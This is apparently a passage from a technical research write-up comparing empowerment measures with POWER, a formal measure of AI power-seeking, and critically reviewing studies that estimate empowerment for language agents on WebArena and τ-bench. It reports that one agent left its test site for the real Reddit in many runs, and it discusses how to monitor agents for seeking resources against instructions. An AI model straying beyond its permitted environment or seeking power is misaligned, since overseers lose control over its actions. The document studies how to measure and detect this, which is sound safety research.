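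Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a definition of this kind, in which actions can also depend on what the agent has observed. In a deterministic environment, empowerment defined this way is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

Even this version can rank states differently from POWER. If the left-hand room in the eight-state environment had three high states instead of one, the agent could stay at low or visit any high state, but it would have to return to low after each visit. From low in the right-hand room, the agent can settle in either of two states.

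| Measure | Left, with three high states | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over final states, any horizon | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over whole 10-step trajectories | 12.6 bits | 10 bits |
| Trajectories from fixed deterministic policies | 2 bits | 1.6 bits |
| POWER at γ = 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The agent on the left has more possible futures, but it must spend at least half of its time in low. Its POWER is 1/2 + 0.3/(1 + γ), which is below 2/3 when γ is above 0.8. Empowerment counts the extra trajectories but doesn't account for how much of each one the agent spends in states it may not want to be in.

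### Control over irrelevant details

Empowerment also counts control that serves no goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways a robot could respond to a person. After the first, the person can flip any of seven switches but can't reach any of four goals. After the second, the person can reach every goal but the switches don't work. The person's empowerment over three steps is 9 bits after the first response and 3.7 bits after the second.

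POWER avoids this mistake only under some reward distributions. The switches have 128 settings, so with an independent uniform reward for every state, a very far-sighted person has POWER 0.99 with the switches and 0.83 with the goals. If rewards depend only on which goal the person has reached, if any, POWER falls to 0.50 with the switches and stays at 0.83 with the goals.

A researcher can make a similar correction to empowerment by leaving the switches out of the sensed state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows this by measuring an agent's influence on only part of the future state. The switches would then contribute 0 bits, but the researcher still has to decide which details matter, as with POWER.

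Empowerment handles random irrelevant details better than POWER does. In the earlier example with ten outcomes and 20 randomly set light switches, independent rewards brought POWER down almost to 1/2. Empowerment stays at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, because the agent can still choose among the ten outcomes and the random switch settings carry no information about its choice.

### Bounding POWER with empowerment

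In deterministic environments with IID rewards, empowerment gives a proven upper limit on POWER. Turner's earlier bound assumes that the agent can occupy the best reachable state at every step. The number of states it can reach at step t is 2^Eₜ, so the bound becomes

POWER(s, γ) ≤ (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ⁻¹ × M(2^Eₜ)

where t starts at 1 and M(k) is the average of the largest of k rewards, or k/(k + 1) if rewards are uniform. This means that a state with at most 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon has a POWER of at most 2/3. For A and B the bound is exact, so their empowerment at all horizons, weighted by γ, gives the correct POWER even though no single horizon does. For the left-hand room with three high states, the bound is 0.80, well above the true value of 0.65.

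Turner also proposed a lower bound, but only as a conjecture. It applies to deterministic environments that contain a state the agent can never leave. For every step t,

POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − wₜ) × average reward + wₜ × M(2^Eₜ)

where wₜ = (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ is the weight of step t. The idea is that an agent can aim for the best state available at one step and get at least the average reward the rest of the time.

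Even where this bound holds, it ranks states poorly. At γ = 0.5, it puts B (0.65) above A (0.58), although A's true POWER is higher (0.67 versus 0.65). The bound is exact for B but too low for A because it counts the agent's choice at only one step. At γ = 0.99, no single step has a weight above 0.01, so with uniform rewards the bound cannot exceed 0.505.

Taken literally, the conjecture is also false. Suppose an agent chooses between X and Y, then must alternate between them forever. A separate shutdown state satisfies the condition about a permanent state. At γ = 0.5 with uniform rewards, the conjecture implies a POWER of at least 0.583, but it is actually 0.556. Choosing the better state first forces the agent into the worse one next, so it gets less than the average reward at that step. A narrower conjecture by Turner avoids this case by counting only states that the agent can reach at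 step t and at no other time.

### Effective empowerment and average reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues, 2024) studies effective empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions carry about future states under the policy it actually follows. It is the discounted sum over time of the mutual information between the current action and the state a random number of steps later, with γ setting the distribution of that number. Researchers can estimate it from recorded behaviour, which makes it attractive for studying language agents.

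Effective empowerment can be very different in two states with the same POWER. For example, A and low in the right-hand room both have POWER 2/3. If the agent acts at random at γ = 0.99, it has about 1 bit of effective empowerment at A, because its first action determines the rest of the future. In the right-hand room, it has only about 0.007 bits, because later random moves soon erase the effect of each action. The two measures differ because POWER accounts for the agent's ability to choose again, whereas effective empowerment measures the influence of each action separately.

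Myers and colleagues proved a result connecting effective empowerment with average reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions. Information is in natural units, where 1 bit is about 0.69, and the paper's average reward lies between 0 and 1. The result has four conditions:

1. The rewards of all states add up to a fixed total, and every way of dividing that total is equally likely.
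2. Some pair of policies for the person and the assistant gives every state a positive chance of occurring.
3. The person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability.
4. The discount rate is close enough to 1.

The third condition is essential, as the earlier example of the agent that confuses two doors and always gets the worse reward shows. Across many goals, the confused agent's actions carry exactly as much information about the outcome as those of an agent that always chooses correctly, so both have 1 bit of effective empowerment. But when rewards are uniformly distributed, the confused agent earns only half as much on average.

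The guarantee also becomes weaker as the agent becomes more rational. Rearranging the inequality gives an average reward of at least (e/β) × √(effective empowerment). With an effective empowerment of 1 natural unit, the guaranteed reward is 0.27 at β = 10 but only 0.0027 at β = 1,000. POWER assumes optimal policies, which correspond to an infinite β, where the guaranteed reward is zero.

Permanent outcomes cause a more serious problem. The proof assumes that, for a fixed policy, the far future does not depend on the current state or action, but the second condition doesn't guarantee this. Every state is reachable from A, so A satisfies the condition, but the agent's first action there determines its entire future. At β = 1 and γ near 1, the left side of the inequality is √0.69, or 0.83. The right side can't exceed 1/e, or 0.37, so the inequality fails.

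*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) restates the result for a single language agent, with the same reachability condition. Its version adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the reward, so a high value on the right-hand side doesn't necessarily mean that the agent achieves its goals.

Even where the inequality holds, it can't rank individual states by POWER, because it applies to an agent's behaviour over a whole run and gives only a minimum reward. A policy with a higher minimum can still earn less than another.

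### How often the rankings agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a link in the opposite direction, from success at goals to empowerment. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no trajectory can satisfy two of them, and the agent achieves its goal with average probability p, where p is at least 1/N. Then its empowerment over whole trajectories is at least

log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(N − 1)

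where h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the agent succeeds. With four goals and a 90% success rate, this is 1.37 bits. An agent with less empowerment than that can't achieve the four goals 90% of the time on average. The reverse doesn't follow, as the example with seven switches shows.

They also tested how closely the rankings match in randomly generated environments. Each of the 1,000 environments had 50 states, and the agent had eight actions in each state. Each action led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the agent always took the action most likely to achieve its goal.

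The experiment compared empowerment with the lower limit above, which ranks states in the same order as the average success rate. If the outcomes are permanent and each reward function gives a reward of 1 to a single random outcome, that success rate is also the state's POWER. The experiment therefore compared empowerment with one version of POWER, although the researchers did not present it that way.

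The average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, which means that about 79% of pairs of states were in the same order, far more than the 50% expected by chance. However, the test favoured empowerment, because every outcome was a goal and there were no irrelevant details for the agent to control.

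## Can an empowerment estimate stand in for POWER in language and web environments?

Empowerment estimates can't yet stand in for POWER in language and web environments. They can measure how strongly an agent's actions influence what happens next, but not how well the agent could achieve a range of goals. No published work appears to have tested whether these estimates rank situations in the same order as POWER.

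Researchers have estimated empowerment, but apparently not POWER, on websites and in customer-service software, because estimating empowerment requires much less information. To estimate POWER on a shopping site, a researcher would have to sample many reward functions over its pages and find a good policy for each one. Estimating empowerment requires only records of what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw later.

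### How EELMA works

Song and colleagues developed EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) for agents that read and write text. An early project page, *EELMA* (2025), describes it as a method for "quantifying POWER of LM agents". In the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Song and colleagues make the narrower claim that empowerment correlates with average task performance.

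EELMA estimates effective empowerment, the influence of an agent's actions under its own policy, in five steps:

1. Record an agent working on many tasks. From each record, take an observation, the action that followed it, and another observation from a random number of steps later.
2. Convert the three texts into short lists of numbers, using a pretrained text encoder and a small network.
3. Train one score to pick out the true later observation from a batch of 256, given only the current observation.
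4. Train a second score to do the same, given both the current observation and the action.
5. Subtract the first score from the second and average the differences.

Each score estimates how much more likely the later observation is than in the records as a whole. Suppose a web page has two links, which the agent clicks equally often. Each link always leads to a different page, and each of those pages makes up 1% of the records. Given the current page, the correct later page has a probability of 50%, which is 50 times its share of the records, so the score is log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. Given the click as well, the probability is 100%, so the score is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The difference of 1 bit is the information in the click.

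Each score also contains some error, and the two errors may not cancel. Each training objective gives a lower bound on the information it measures, but the difference between two lower bounds is not necessarily a lower bound on the true difference, so the final estimate can be too high or too low.

### Does it match direct calculation?

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games that were small enough for them to calculate effective empowerment by counting how often each action led to each later state. In the first, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5×5 grid containing boxes. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Tower of Hanoi with four disks and three rods, which has 81 possible configurations.

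Across states, the Spearman correlation between EELMA's values and the counted values was between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings). As one would expect, EELMA's values were lowest when fixed boxes trapped the agent, higher when it had a way out, and highest when it could move the boxes.

The researchers then had a small language model reword the observations. Counting fails on reworded text because it treats every new wording as a new state.

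| Method | Grid: mean, bits | Grid: error per state, bits | Hanoi: mean, bits | Hanoi: error per state, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed wording | 0.134 | (reference) | 0.295 | (reference) |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 0.158 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.127 |

The grid results are good, but the Hanoi results are hard to reconcile. With varied wording, EELMA's mean fell to less than a tenth of the reference value, a difference of 0.270 bits. The table reports a root-mean-square error of only 0.127, but that error can't be smaller than the error in the mean if both give each state the same weight. Song and colleagues say in an appendix that performance depends on how faithfully the rewording preserves the state. One rewording listed the four disks as "quadruple", "third",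 "pair" and "first".

In the same study, a language model given only the definition of empowerment and a summary of the agent's moves overestimated the agent's empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25.

### Does it track performance?

In the games, agents with more empowerment generally earned more reward. When Song and colleagues stopped asking the agent to reason before acting, both its reward and its empowerment fell. Empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Hanoi.

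They then tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on self-contained copies of websites, and compared empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on GitLab (a site for sharing code), Reddit and Shopping Admin (the management side of an online shop), but no relationship in Shopping. The table shows the published averages for three of the models, with empowerment in bits followed by discounted reward.

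| Domain | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.51 / 0.063 | 0.42 / 0.032 | 0.38 / 0.035 |
| Reddit | 0.71 / 0.054 | 0.42 / 0.015 | 0.39 / 0.032 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.46 / 0.069 | 0.36 / 0.046 | 0.36 / 0.060 |
| Shopping | 0.69 / 0.066 | 0.50 / 0.070 | 0.55 / 0.059 |

These averages support a weaker conclusion than the correlations suggest. On GitLab and Reddit, o3 earned more reward than GPT-4o-mini but had less empowerment. With even one pair in the wrong order, a rank correlation across four models can't exceed 0.8, so the reported figures must be based on more than the four averages, perhaps on separate training runs of EELMA. Repeated runs on the same records would not be independent evidence about the agents.

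The choice of performance measure also matters. On Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini, but had the least empowerment of the three. It usually took more steps than GPT-4o, which lowered its discounted reward.

Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse, reaching at most 0.16. In τ-bench, a benchmark where agents handle customer-service requests using software tools, the correlation was 0.71 across six combinations. A rank correlation must reach about 0.50 with 16 independent points, or 0.89 with six, to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so neither result is conclusive.

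### High scores without useful control

Song and colleagues suggest that the Shopping result reflects a different bottleneck. The agents could already move around the site fairly well, but many tasks required them to reason about prices.

On the test version of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3 but performed poorly. In 43 of 106 runs it left the test site, often for the real Reddit. The variety of outside pages raised its empowerment score without helping it finish its tasks. A score raised this way may be a useful warning to someone monitoring an agent, since the agent did reach places it wasn't meant to go. But they can't tell from the score alone whether the agent strayed or was good at its assigned work.

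Results from the τ-bench retail domain are more worrying for the measure. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 passed only 3–7% of tasks there, and the smaller models had more empowerment. The smaller models made up many kinds of invalid request, and each kind produced a different error message, so their actions carried a lot of information about what they would see next even though they rarely completed a task.

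The pooled correlation of 0.71 does not show this reversal, because a pooled correlation can be high mainly due to the difference between two domains. For example, all three airline results could be higher than all three retail results on both measures. The pooled correlation would then be 0.77 even if the models were in the correct order for airlines but in reverse order for retail.

### The login study

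Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining access to more resources. They modified the Shopping Admin site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. It failed in all 20 runs without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords (0.154 against −0.112) but not statistically significant for usernames, partly because only 22 username entries were invalid.

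True empowerment can't be negative, so a negative estimate is an error, and the true value may well be close to zero. EELMA can produce negative estimates because it subtracts one learned score from another. For example, if the score with the action should be 5.2 bits but comes out at 5.0, and the score without it is 5.1, the difference is −0.1 instead of 0.1.

An exact calculation might not separate valid from invalid passwords so clearly. For one action, the exact value measures how much the action changes the probabilities of later states compared with what usually follows. If an agent enters valid and invalid passwords equally often, and valid ones always lead to one page while invalid ones always lead to another that keeps the agent locked out, both actions have a value of 1 bit. In the study, the agent entered valid passwords 244 times and invalid ones 265 times, so valid entries were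 not especially rare.

Estimating POWER would instead mean comparing the page before login with the page after it. Logging in was also part of the assignment, and the published instructions give the agent the address of a page with the login details. The study therefore shows that EELMA can identify an important action, but not that it can detect an agent seeking power against its instructions.

### Why effective empowerment is closer to suboptimal POWER

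EELMA depends on what the agent does, so it is closer to suboptimal POWER than to POWER. If an agent can't find the password, EELMA doesn't count what is behind the login page, while POWER counts it in full, as in the lottery example.

Suboptimal POWER, however, also requires the agent to use its influence to serve its goal, which the small retail models rarely managed.

Goals still affect the estimate through the tasks in the records. Suppose a skilled agent can take either of two routes, and each task requires one of them. If the tasks are evenly split, the agent's first action carries 1 bit of information. If 90% of tasks require the same route, it carries only 0.47 bits, and if all tasks require the same route, it carries none. The agent has the same options and succeeds every time in all three cases. Song and colleagues needed more records than WebArena's own tasks provided, so they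 added goals written by a language model. Those goals influenced the empowerment estimates, although the estimator used no reward data.

The performance tests are also poorly suited to this question because they compare models on the same site, checking whether more capable ones have more empowerment, whereas POWER is usually used to compare states for the same agent. They also use the reward that agents achieved, not the most they could have achieved. In the games, Song and colleagues did compare estimates for individual states, but only with directly counted effective empowerment. Even perfect agreement would show that EELMA estimates effective empowerment well, not that effective empowerment ranks states as POWER does.

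### Newer estimators

Estimating the maximum empowerment instead of the current policy's empowerment would remove one of these differences. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate this maximum using only recorded data in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. Their method learns 50 "skills", each a separate policy, and predicts where each would lead. It then adjusts the skills to make their futures as easy to tell apart as possible. They point out that a current policy's empowerment can be a very weak lower bound on the maximum.

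They tested the method in simulated mazes and robotics tasks. In one maze, empowerment was highest at junctions and low in dead ends. In another, it dropped sharply at teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit. A version of EELMA adapted to these tasks captured the broad pattern, but its estimates were noisy. The true values were too hard to calculate, so they could only judge whether the empowerment maps looked right.

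The estimates also depended on the recorded behaviour. In a simulated football task, most records near the ball showed the same action, dribbling. When the skills had to stay too close to the records, the map showed low empowerment at the ball, where it should have been highest.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a lower bound on maximal empowerment while an agent explores, and trains the agent to seek states where the estimate is high. In a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to make tools and build houses. The researchers had to limit the empowerment measure to the agent's inventory, because otherwise the agent could have gained empowerment by controlling its own health, including by learning to reduce it.

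A poor substitute matters more when people train agents to maximise it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues) proposes training language-model assistants to increase a person's empowerment, so that they hand back control when there is an important decision to make.

### A theorem that does not give a ranking

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove a direct connection between empowerment and reward. They let an agent choose among skills after learning its reward function, and show that the average reward per step from the best skill is at least about half the empowerment, measured in natural units. An optimal policy does at least as well as any skill, so the same lower bound applies to average optimal value after multiplying it by 1 − γ:

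(1 − γ) × average optimal value ≥ empowerment / 2 (approximately)

The rewards here are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and a variance that, in the simplest case, equals the number of states. This makes the bound very weak on a large website. If a site has 10,000 states and a far-sighted agent can choose between two permanent outcomes, the agent's empowerment is 0.69 nats. The lower bound on its average reward is then about 0.34 per step, while the actual average is about 56.

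Ji and colleagues stress that the bound doesn't rank states. In their example, an agent in one state can reach either of two outcomes with certainty, while an agent in the other can aim for any of three outcomes and reaches the intended one with probability 23/30 (about 77%). The first state has more empowerment, but in their calculation the second gives a higher average reward.

That reversal partly comes from how they scale rewards, because they use a larger variance for the state with three outcomes. With the same uniform IID rewards for both, the first state is slightly better on both measures. But a modest increase in reliability produces a genuine reversal:

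| State | Maximal empowerment | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Three outcomes, 77% reliable | 0.57 bits | 0.663 |
| Three outcomes, 85% reliable | 0.83 bits | 0.694 |

An agent with three options that are each 85% reliable has less empowerment than an agent with two certain options, but it does better on average at a randomly chosen goal.

Two further results from the same paper apply to text environments. If some differences between states matter much more than others, an agent can have any amount of empowerment and still gain nothing from being able to choose. If states vary continuously and similar states have similar rewards, an agent can have unlimited empowerment over outcomes that are all worth nearly the same. A thousand error messages with slightly different wording come close to this second case, since they can carry about 10 bits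 but a customer may not care which one appears.

### The missing comparison

The most useful test would calculate both measures at the same states of a mid-sized environment, such as the 220-cell grid. The closest existing test, by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, compared maximal empowerment with success rates in small random environments but did not include an estimate from recorded behaviour.

A researcher could estimate both empowerment and average optimal value at each state from the solutions to one set of planning problems. To calculate empowerment on a 5×5 grid, Ji and colleagues drew 500 random reward functions for each starting state and found the visit distribution with the highest total reward for each function. They then used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find how much information a choice among those distributions could carry. Each solution also gives an optimal value, and the mean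 of the 500 values estimates average optimal value for that reward distribution.

The next step would be to describe the grid in text, record a language model moving around it, and run EELMA on the records. This would show how much of any disagreement with POWER comes from the agent's imperfect policy, from measuring information instead of reward, and from EELMA's estimation errors. The grid should include irrelevant switches, one-way doors and moves with uncertain results, because the measures are most likely to disagree in those cases. The test should also repeat the POWER calculation with rewards that depend on only a few features.

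Researchers still could not compute POWER itself on a real website, but they could measure suboptimal POWER directly. They could save the site at two points, such as just before and just after login, start the same agent from each, and give it the same list of tasks. The difference in average discounted reward would measure how much power the login gave that agent over those tasks. By the earlier sampling bound, 185 randomly drawn tasks are enough to estimate one page's average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and WebArena's Shopping Admin domain has 182. Researchers could then run EELMA on separate records from the same pages to check whether it ranks them in the same order as suboptimal POWER does.
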